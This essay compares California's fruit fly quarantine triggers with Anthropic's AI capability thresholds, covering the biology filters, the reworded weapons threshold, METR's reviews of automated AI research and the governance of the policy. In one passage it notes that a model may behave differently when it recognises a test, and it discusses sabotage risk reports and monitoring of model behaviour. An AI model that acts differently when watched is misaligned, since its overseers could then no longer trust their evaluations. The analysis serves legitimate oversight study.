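No feasible trial could show that the yearly chance is below 1 in 100,000. A company that waited for proof before switching on a filter this cheap would be demanding evidence that has no bearing on the decision. The invented figures would have to be wrong by a large factor to change this conclusion. Even if gaps in coverage cut the narrow filter's effect to a tenth, the filter would break even at a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000.

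The broad filter is harder to justify. Evidence matters at a threshold of 1 in 600, because a reasonable person might put the chance above or below it. Blocking most of biology also does harm that the company's accounts leave out, such as delaying treatments. A rule of acting only when the danger has been shown has advantages here, because it obliges the developer to produce evidence that biologists can contest.

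Its weakness is that results arrive late. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, when Anthropic's most capable model was Opus 4.6, several releases after Opus 4. A company that had waited for their result would have seen no significant effect and left the filters off. It would then have had about two months before Mythos Preview probably crossed the threshold. If the weights had been stolen, turning the filters on later would not have corrected the mistake.

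Acting early also gave Anthropic time to find faults in its safeguards while its models were less dangerous. Anthropic cited this as one of its reasons in 2025, and it is a good one, although the contractor gap lasted until the month Mythos Preview appeared.

### A narrower threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's separate threshold for novel weapons concerns teams that already have expertise and moderate resources. In February 2026, the company judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help these teams produce such weapons. It rated the risk as low, but with substantial uncertainty.

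Version 3.3 of the policy, which took effect on May 26, changed the threshold from a model that could "significantly help" these attackers to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic reported that its models may give these attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the earlier wording, the same finding would probably have put the models over the threshold, or at least made it impossible to rule out that they had crossed it.

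Anthropic said it made the revision to better track the danger it has in mind. This reasoning has some merit. A good research assistant significantly helps almost any scientist, so models that added little to the risk of a catastrophe might have met the old wording. If a shortage of expertise holds attackers back, a threshold should depend on whether a model can replace that expertise.

But a lack of expertise may not be the only obstacle. Thezvi accepts it as a reasonable main scenario but worries that the new wording ignores every other route. He also expects developers to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless, and would rather they kept to it and accepted the consequences. HGCA could cite counts of spare flowers when it raised the beetle threshold for thin crops, but outsiders have a harder time checking a change in how a danger is described, especially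 when the change comes as models are approaching the old threshold.

Anthropic blocked nearly all of biology for Fable 5, which was stricter than its revised threshold required, because it had placed the model below the line for novel weapons. The evidence for such placements remains thin. When Anthropic later concluded that Mythos 5.1 was also below that line, it relied mostly on the judgement of outside specialists, possibly fewer than ten. The conclusion is probably right, but in 2025 a conclusion that was only probably right was not enough to keep Opus 4 under the weaker safeguards.

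## Fruit fly quarantines in California: thresholds for a pest that is not tolerated

If traps in a California city catch two Mediterranean fruit flies within three miles of each other and within one life cycle, the state puts more than 60 square miles under quarantine. Officials act because the two flies suggest that others are breeding nearby, even though two flies do no measurable damage themselves. Similarly, AI companies switched on safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out a dangerous ability in their models.

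### Why the flies have no injury level

The Mediterranean fruit fly, or Medfly, lays its eggs under the skin of more than 250 kinds of fruit and vegetables, and the larvae tunnel through the flesh. It has lived in Hawaii since 1910 but officially has no permanent population on the United States mainland. The Californian crops it could attack were worth $17.93 billion in 2024, according to the *Proclamation of Emergency Program for the Mediterranean Fruit Fly* (2025) from the California Department of Food and Agriculture (CDFA).

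The injury-level formula assumes that losses grow with the number of insects, so a few are tolerable. With Medfly, much of the loss would come from buyers, who react even to a few flies. CBS News reported that an infestation can lead other states and foreign countries to ban produce from an entire region. A grower with a clean orchard could lose markets because of flies in somebody's backyard. *From trickle to flood* (Papadopoulos, Plant and Carey, 2013) cites a 1995 estimate that an established Medfly population would cost $493 million to $875 million a year directly, and that an embargo would add $564 million.

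Growers cannot prevent this by each following their own threshold, because a grower who tolerates a few flies exposes the neighbours, and spraying achieves little if the neighbours do not spray too. For the region as a whole, early action is easy to justify. If an eradication programme cost $10 million (an invented figure) and always worked, then by the break-even rule for spraying it would pay for itself whenever the chance of establishment was above about 2%, even counting only one year of the lowest direct cost.

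### From the first fly to a quarantine

The federal Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) publishes triggers for each group of species. These are the main ones in its *Cooperative Fruit Fly Emergency Response Triggers & Guidelines* (2020). Where the trigger is more than one fly, the finds must be within three miles of each other and within one life cycle.

| What officials find | Extra traps | Eradication treatment | Quarantine |
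|---|---|---|---|
| Medfly adults | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mexican fruit fly adults | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Oriental fruit fly adults | 1 | 2 | 8, or 6 if any is within 4.5 miles of commercial host crops |
| A mated female, larva or pupa of any of these species | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A lone male may have arrived in a traveller's fruit and may die without mating. A larva or a mated female is evidence of breeding, so one is enough for all three measures. California makes an exception where it is already releasing sterile flies, because the female may have mated with a sterile male. Under CDFA's *Section 3406. Mediterranean Fruit Fly Interior Quarantine* (2025), a mated Medfly in such an area counts only as one of the two adults.

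After finding the first Medfly, officials have 72 hours to set extra traps across 81 square miles. They place 125 in the central square mile, 50 in each of the eight around it, and 10 to 25 per square mile further out, for a total of about 1,725. For the first week they check the central traps daily. They may also cut open fruit from the property where they found the fly to look for larvae.

In San Jose, CDFA confirmed one fly on August 11, 2025 and a second by the next day, and the quarantine began on August 19. Aircraft then released sterile males within 3.5 miles of each find at a target rate of 250,000 per square mile per week, or about 9.6 million a week for a single circle of that size. Wild females that mate with sterile males lay infertile eggs, and the method works best with about 100 sterile flies to each wild one. Crews also spray insecticidal bait within 200 metres of a find to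 kill females that have already mated. Where they have evidence of breeding, they remove all fruit from every property within 100 metres.

The oriental fruit fly has a higher quarantine trigger, so treatment can start well before any restriction on trade. In July 2026, two of these flies in Long Beach led to treatment of about nine square miles, according to CDFA's *Proclamation of Emergency Program for the Oriental Fruit Fly* (2026). Crews put out 300 bait stations per square mile, each with a lure and an insecticide to kill males. CDFA treated the two flies as evidence of an infestation, although an infestation under its quarantine rule requires six or eight adults. The two definitions are inconsistent, but it makes sense to require more evidence before stopping fruit sales than before putting bait on utility poles.

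APHIS does not explain how it derived the counts. They may differ partly because the oriental fly's lure is very attractive to males, whereas Medfly lures work over only a few yards. Trapping two Medflies therefore probably means there are more unseen flies than trapping two oriental flies does.

The size of the quarantine is also partly based on custom. CDFA chose a 4.5-mile radius for Medfly by tripling the 1.5 miles that the fly travels when host plants are available. It uses the same radius for the Mexican fruit fly, which can travel three to five miles over its life. CDFA (2026) calls the distance an "operational standard" that has worked in past eradications.

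### When a quarantine ends

A quarantine ends when three life cycles have passed since the last find that triggered it, with no further flies that meet the criteria. Insects develop faster in warm weather, so CDFA measures a Medfly life cycle in accumulated heat. At a steady temperature above 54.3°F:

days per life cycle = 622 ÷ (temperature in °F − 54.3)

One life cycle takes about 40 days at 70°F, so three take four months. At 60°F, three take almost eleven months. For the first two San Jose flies, CDFA projected that the third life cycle would end on April 17, 2026. The quarantine grew from 109 to 241 square miles, evidently because of further finds, and CDFA (2026) announced its end on July 21.

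### What an empty trap shows

*Can Polyphagous Invasive Tephritid Pest Populations Escape Detection for Years Under Favorable* (McInnis, Hendrichs and colleagues, 2017) describes California's network of more than 94,000 fruit fly traps. Staff move the traps every four to six weeks, so the network samples over 300,000 properties a year. Density ranges from ten trap sites per square mile in the riskiest places to one per six square miles.

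Even ten traps per square mile leave large gaps. If a Medfly lure attracts flies from ten yards away, a generous estimate, ten traps cover about 0.1% of the square mile at any moment. The 125 traps placed around a find cover 1.3%. Flies move, so the chance of catching one during its life is higher, but the official triggers include no estimate of that chance.

Suppose the traps catch each fly with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that they catch none of N flies is (1 − q)^N, the same calculation as for a run of failed attempts in an AI test. If q is 1%, the traps would miss all 100 flies in a group 37% of the time. Waiting for three life cycles makes a catch more likely, especially if the population is growing. The table assumes a q of 1% and ten flies in the first generation.

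| Growth per generation | Total flies over three generations | Chance that the traps catch none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 74% |
| Threefold | 130 | 27% |
| Tenfold | 1,110 | about 1 in 70,000 |

Three life cycles without a detection are strong evidence against a fast-growing population but weak evidence against one that stays small. Entomologists disagree about whether fruit fly populations in California can stay that small for years.

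### The dispute over hidden populations

Carey, an entomologist at the University of California, Davis, argued in 1991 that Medfly was already established in the state. In 2013, Carey, Papadopoulos and Plant extended the argument to at least five and perhaps nine species, including the oriental and Mexican fruit flies. They counted more than 250 emergency eradication projects. The authorities had declared every one successful, yet the same species kept reappearing. In squares 14 km across in the Los Angeles area, the estimated chance of another find within five years was 79% for the oriental fly, 70% for the Mexican fly and 55% for Medfly.

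Officials attribute the repeated finds to new introductions in cargo and luggage. Papadopoulos and colleagues objected that other places receive infested fruit too. California's ports accounted for less than a fifth of the insects that inspectors intercepted in the southern states at risk, yet most of those states had found no fruit flies in the field. They also compared the repeat finds with random introductions into the same squares, and found that all three species recurred in the Los Angeles area more often than chance would explain.

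They acknowledged that this test does not account for differences in habitat and trapping effort, which is a serious weakness. McInnis and colleagues report that officials put the most traps near airports and seaports, in densely populated areas, and where the climate suits the flies. Newly arrived flies would tend to land and survive in the same places, and the extra traps there would catch more of them.

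Gutierrez, Ponti and Gilioli replied in the same journal that recurrence does not confirm establishment (*Comments on the concept of ultra-low, cryptic tropical fruit fly populations*, 2014). They asked why Medfly, if established, had not built up measurable populations in more than 35 years, when the olive fly had spread widely. Papadopoulos and colleagues had suggested that populations of newly arrived species can grow slowly for a long time, and that repeated treatments keep numbers down. A model by Gutierrez and Ponti, based on the fly's response to weather, indicated that a permanent Medfly population was unlikely in the San Francisco Bay Area but that coastal southern California was suitable. The model therefore does not refute the claim that Medfly is established in Los Angeles.

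McInnis and colleagues cited a review of 211 fruit fly programmes in 31 countries, of which only about 7% had failed. If those programmes judged success by empty traps, as California does, we cannot tell from the figure whether undetected flies survived. Shelly, Lance and colleagues continued the exchange in December 2017 with *To Repeat*, a second article on the same question.

Papadopoulos and colleagues accepted that the programmes had kept fly numbers low enough to meet the legal standard for trade. They thought most of the state should still count as free of risk, and they did not want trading partners to close their markets. But they objected to treating meeting the trade standard as proof that no flies remained, because resident flies would need long-term management as well as better border checks.

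### Outbreaks since 2023

In 2023, California had outbreaks of several fruit fly species, and Agri-Pulse reported that the response exposed strains on the state's capacity. The outbreaks led to the Western Hemisphere's first quarantine for the Queensland fruit fly, according to The Packer's *California ag department lifts invasive fruit fly quarantines in Southern California*. The state lifted its large quarantines in 2024, but Medfly soon returned, and two Caribbean fruit flies led to a quarantine of 75 square miles in Los Angeles County.

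Either side could cite what then happened in the Bay Area. Officials found more than 100 Medflies around Fremont within six months. They lifted the quarantine there on July 31, 2025, after three generations without a find (APHIS, 2025). Eleven days later, CDFA confirmed the first San Jose fly. CDFA (2025) described that infestation as "new and separate", and APHIS (2026) later called it "transient". No one could tell from trap counts alone whether the San Jose flies were new arrivals or descendants of the Fremont flies.

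San Diego County has had a Mexican fruit fly quarantine since March 2026. *Newly renamed La Mesa Mexican fruit fly quarantine area in San Diego* (Gutiérrez, 2026) reports that officials expanded it in June after finding a mated female, and again in September, when it covered more than 300 acres of commercial farmland. CDFA's plant health director, Victoria Hornbaker, told India Currents that the state had eradicated three quarantined infestations in 2026 and was "winning". Asian Journal's *California officials say invasive fruit flies are testing state defenses* (2026) reports that a senior state official acknowledged at an August briefing that resources may not be keeping pace with the threat. In a 2024 seminar abstract published by UC ANR, Carey warned that many eradication programmes were turning into permanent control.

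### Who decides, who pays and who can object

CDFA defines the infested area, and the quarantine takes effect once the county's agricultural commissioner requests it. The head of CDFA can also proclaim an emergency and order treatment, and officials can get a warrant to enter the property of a resident who refuses. APHIS controls movement between states and lifts its restrictions separately. In San Jose, it lifted them three weeks after the state lifted its own.

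A federal working group can reassess the APHIS triggers, but California's are regulations, so CDFA must follow the state's rule-making procedure to change them, as it did after the 2023 outbreaks. Since January 2025, one more fly inside a quarantine no longer expands it automatically, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2024). CDFA may still choose to expand it. Like Anthropic's rewording of its threshold for novel weapons, this change loosened a rule when it was likely to apply often. But the fly rule is written in counts, miles and life cycles, so outsiders can work out exactly which finds no longer expand a quarantine automatically.

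Public money pays for the detection traps, and federal grants support eradication. Growers bear other costs, which CDFA's *Invasive Fruit Fly Quarantine Guide for Growers* sets out. Those within 100 metres of a larva or mated female must remove and dispose of their fruit at their own expense. Growers with a fly on their own property cannot send fresh fruit out for packing. Other growers in the quarantine can treat or process the fruit after harvest. Those more than half a mile from any find can instead treat the crop with bait before harvest, at least four times over at least 30 days. CDFA (2023) acknowledged the burden but argued that an established population would cost far more.

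Residents bear much of the inconvenience. The San Jose quarantine contained 59 acres of commercial farmland, about 0.04% of its area. People with a backyard orange tree could not give the fruit away without a permit, a rule meant mainly to protect orchards elsewhere.

Anyone affected can appeal the quarantine boundary within ten working days, and CDFA must answer within another ten. The burden of proof is on the person who wants less protection, who must present "clear and convincing evidence". The quarantine stays in force during the appeal.

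### What carries over to severe AI risks

Farm thresholds depend on being able to estimate a pest's density and tolerate some damage. Fruit fly triggers depend on neither, which makes them more relevant to AI catastrophes. They also specify how to respond to weak evidence. One fly leads to a much larger search within three days, while a larva leads straight to quarantine. An AI developer could similarly commit to running a larger test by a fixed date whenever a result is ambiguous. Direct evidence, such as a model breaking into a well-defended system on its own, could trigger the strictest safeguards regardless of the model's average test score.

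The people who would lose sales under a quarantine do not decide whether to impose one. At AI companies, executives generally judge their own models, although the bills before Congress would give a regulator some comparable powers. A regulator could also borrow the quarantine appeal rule and keep safeguards in place while a company contests them.

It is harder to show that an AI model lacks a capability than to show that an area is free of flies. A growing fly population becomes easier to detect, so each month without a catch adds evidence that the flies are gone. Waiting reveals little about what a fixed model can do, and testers learn more only by making further or better attempts to elicit the capability. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas flies do not recognise traps as traps.

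The largest difference between fruit fly quarantines and AI safeguards is in how well people can recover from acting too late. Officials who miss the first flies can often still eradicate the population, as they reported doing in Fremont after more than 100 finds, but a developer cannot recall model weights that thieves have copied. The nearest parallel to stolen weights is the olive fly, which turned up in Los Angeles in 1998. CDFA decided it was already too widespread to eradicate and, within a few years, classed it as established. If officials instead act too early, on two flies that were not breeding, the restrictions end within months. AI safeguards can also be reversed, which favours switching them on early.

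## Automated AI research at Anthropic: a threshold revised, forecast and declared met

Anthropic can change a capability threshold with the approval of its own board, whereas California must follow a formal procedure to change the counts that trigger a fruit fly quarantine. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research three times. On November 9, it judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its share offering, it disclosed that it had met the threshold. Both judgements could be correct, because the filing relied on what Anthropic expected from future models.

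Most thresholds describe an amount, such as the number of aphids on a plant or how much a model helps a novice. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mainly describes a rate, the speed at which AI improves when AI does much of the research. The company fears that faster research would bring all other dangerous abilities sooner. That would shorten the lead time for every other capability threshold, much as a faster-growing aphid population leaves a grower less time to spray.

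### Nine versions since 2023

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had no threshold for automated research, but it set two safety margins for testing. First, tests should give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous ability. Effective compute is the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so it rises when a developer uses more chips or finds better algorithms. Second, full rounds of tests should be no more than three months apart.

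Anthropic loosened both the testing interval and the buffer in October 2024. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushed testing led to worse elicitation. Its testers had finished their latest round three days late so they could do it better. Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates because no available technique could confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold. It conceded that it might need numerical predictions in future.

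These explanations are reasonable, since a margin that nobody can measure gives little protection. But not knowing the distance to a threshold is also a reason to leave a wider margin, just as an entomologist who was unsure how fast aphids multiply would advise growers to spray earlier.

The 2024 revision also introduced a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, Anthropic split it into two levels. The lower was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute.

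In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required one only if the model had reached that level.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the whole structure. Its threshold for automated research referred to compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, in April, specified that it meant the rate of progress.

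Version 3.4, in July, also clarified whether AI would meet the threshold by merely offsetting a slowdown in research. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI tools restore that pace, then AI has doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the forces slowing research might continue to cancel out AI's help. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and acknowledges that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

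### What has to double

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is full substitution, when its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is dramatic acceleration, which has four conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
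- That rate is also at least twice the fastest it has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

"Double" means two years of progress in one year. In the policy's example, a developer normally triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

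If compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years' worth of improvement in a single year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, used similar reasoning to estimate how much more work researchers would need to do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on research labour and on computing for experiments:

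rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

With experimental compute unchanged, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Researchers also find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra estimates a speed-up of about tenfold for Anthropic's researchers, though she calls this very uncertain. In informal polls in October, the company's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Under Cotra's model, a gain that large could merely double the overall pace.

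### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering its models as of July 15. The company reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to its production systems and that AI had made its research significantly faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not yet believe the speed-up was twofold. The company rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, interprets that rating as less confident than in February because the models had become too capable for the company's best task-based tests and some of its biology tests.

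In 2024, Anthropic was testing models' autonomy on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

Anthropic's position changed quickly over the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
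|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's Risk Report | Speed-up below a factor of two |
| October 26 | Original share-offering filing | Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only after it had occurred |
| November 2 | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review of the Risk Report | Plausible that models had crossed it by July 15 |
| November 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
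| November 10 | Second amendment | Met, based on expected models and the overall rate of progress |

In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic also admitted that it had failed to identify a past acceleration until afterwards. Zinner (2026) compared the three filings in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The November 10 version dropped a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. A company selling shares must disclose important risks to investors, and that duty seems to have prompted disclosure before the safety policy did.

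### Whether Anthropic had already crossed it

METR studied the question with unusual access. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and interviews with staff. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. METR had also read the unredacted Risk Report, in which one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, while the public version gave this as less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The unredacted report also called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two, although Anthropic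 thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used a combined benchmark score that Anthropic had adapted from one by Epoch AI. The score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

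Most of the team concluded from this and other evidence that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results testers can grade, so progress on open-ended work may have sped up less. Relatively slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger.

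METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part at first, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. The 80% figure was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her argument is strong if the present rate of progress is compared with the fastest earlier rate, but weaker if it is compared with the rate Anthropic would expect now without AI. Suppose the old rate is 1 and the present rate is 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without it would be 1.2, so AI would have multiplied the rate by only 1.67 (2 ÷ 1.2). For AI to double the rate while accounting for the same share of the increase, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate,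 which is within the range METR considered possible.

The policy requires both comparisons, so METR's central figures do not clearly meet the threshold on observed progress alone, but a modest further acceleration would meet it. That makes Anthropic's reliance on expected progress easier to understand, although the company has not published its calculation.

### Acting before the trend is clear

Benchmarks show faster research only after a delay. Researchers have to find an improvement, build it into a model, train the model and test it. They then need results from several models to tell a lasting change of pace from a single jump.

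In an invented example, the capability scores of a company's models have been rising 15 points a year, and the rate doubles to 30. The company tests a new model every two months, and each score has a standard error of two points. With three models, the 95% margin of error on the new rate is about 17 points a year either way, too wide to exclude the old rate. A fourth model narrows the margin to about 11 points, enough to exclude it. The first and fourth models are six months apart, and in that time the score has risen 15 points, which used to take a year.

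People outside the company learn of a change even later. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace. Adding newer internal models made that explanation untenable in his view and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

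Allowing Anthropic to act on expected progress addresses this delay, much as the lead-time rule lets a soybean grower spray before aphids reach the injury level. The same rule can be written for effective compute:

trigger = dangerous level ÷ (annual growth)^(years of lead time)

The next table applies it to the growth rates in the policy's example.

| Annual growth in effective compute | Growth in six months | How long a sixfold buffer lasts | Buffer needed for a year's preparation |
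|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3-fold | 9.8 months | 9-fold |
| 81-fold | 9-fold | 4.9 months | 81-fold |

At double the earlier rate, the buffer that Anthropic abandoned in 2024 would run out in less than five months. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so a model could pass through that whole buffer between two reports. However, the policy requires a separate analysis within 30 days if the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

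But the aphid rule uses a published injury level, growth rate and lead time, and a grower can count again a few days later to check the forecast. Anthropic does not specify in its filing which future models it expects to meet the threshold, when it expects them to do so, or how much acceleration it expects. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share. Outsiders therefore cannot check the forecast now and will have no stated prediction to compare with what happens.

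Even so, acting on a forecast of danger that can't be checked is better than waiting for a public trend if the response takes little effort. A false alarm would mean that Anthropic had improved its security and monitoring somewhat early. The stronger objection to this forecast is that it requires so little of the company.

### What crossing the threshold requires

The policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold regardless of its competitors. It will:

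- pursue ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined;
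- report on all of this in its Risk Reports, with review by at least one outside party.

Some of this work began well before the threshold was met. Anthropic announced in April that it had launched the planned security projects. After the November determination, it was still assessing the data and the implications, and it promised further reports.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause or to meet its own, much stricter recommendations for the industry. Under those recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument that even state-backed groups could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also have safeguards against its own staff, including the chief executive. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

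Its earlier policies went further. The 2024 version retained a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes a commitment to pause development under the old rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's share-offering documents as showing that it will not slow down alone.

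A few duties apply only to a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold. A full external review is mandatory if a Risk Report covers such a model and its public version omits important evidence. Anthropic based its November determination on models it expected and did not think Mythos 5.2 met the threshold, so it is unclear whether any existing model triggers the mandatory review. A company that declares a threshold met in advance could end up delaying the outside scrutiny that should follow.

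Anthropic has also promised to delay development if it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It would wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. This promise does cover expected models, but the condition about competitors is hard to meet. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has described similar progress in its own research.

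### Who decides and who checks

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Propose changes to the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Approve changes | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Assess the models and draft the Risk Report | Anthropic's own experts |
| Decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
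| Approve the choice of outside reviewers | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Review the Risk Report | Outside organisations, when the policy or the Trust requires it or Anthropic invites them |
| Check that the company followed its procedures | A third party, about once a year |

The Trust is meant to counterbalance the executives. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. But the board only has to consult the Trust about a policy change. The filing also describes a planned special share for the company's founders, which would carry 50.1% of the votes in most shareholder votes, though not those on the directors the Trust elects. Mowshowitz calculates that the founders could overrule the Trust if employees voted with them. Amodei and the Responsible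 Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, are the two people who propose changes to the thresholds. Both are founders, so they would also share control of the special share's votes.

Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz pointed out on his blog, thezvi, that it had not done so for the August report. METR conducted its reviews at Anthropic's invitation. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free.

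METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic, and in May METR (2026) concluded that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its case about automated research. The terms of its later reviews varied. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed another part of the August report, but it neither did so nor redacted anything. For the November work on research speed, METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

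Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could worsen the danger that the threshold concerns. But the details are also commercially valuable, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

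A regulator with a right to see the records could check the figures without publishing them. Mowshowitz endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the figures. Within Anthropic, at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. These internal checks are useful, but most of the people involved work for the company that the threshold is meant to restrain.

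### The charge that the line moved

The July rewording took effect one week before the date by which METR thought the models might have crossed the threshold. Critics already suspected that developers would rewrite thresholds as models approached them, and thezvi had argued this about Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons. The research threshold partly fits that suspicion, because Anthropic reworded it in April and again in July, and the July change excluded a form of acceleration that someone might otherwise have counted.

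METR found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold despite the rewording, and four months later Anthropic itself declared the threshold met. This weakens the charge that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it, because a company doing that would have had little reason to declare the threshold met on the basis of a forecast. The old wording was also ambiguous and would have needed clarification at some point.

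The consequences of crossing the threshold have changed more than the threshold itself. Anthropic gives two main reasons for dropping fixed requirements. It found lists of controls for future models too rigid, because it could not know in advance which controls would work. It also came to believe that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

Holden Karnofsky, who supported the 2026 rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He expected the change to upset people who had understood the policy as a way for the company to bind itself.

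One critic who commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that, in almost every conversation, Anthropic employees had told him the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he thought had been consistent. Elsewhere in the discussion, even that was disputed, because Karnofsky had written a report in favour of "if-then commitments", which tie specific precautions to specific capabilities.

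Karnofsky is right that the text allowed revisions. But people outside the company also relied on what its staff told them, and a commitment that the company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep offers them little protection. The argument about competitors is harder to dismiss, because a pause by one company might achieve little. But it is a better argument for rules that cover every developer than for weaker promises from one.

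### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also write and revise their own frameworks. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, company leaders decide on safeguards with advice from an internal safety group, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change. Google DeepMind's latest revision, in April 2026, added lower levels that trigger action earlier for some risks.

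None of the three companies needs a regulator's permission to reword a capability threshold, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

OpenAI handled the timing of its latest revision differently from Anthropic. It announced the rewrite in August 2026, while it was still testing Astra, but judged the model by the existing wording, so it could not be accused of adjusting the threshold to fit Astra.
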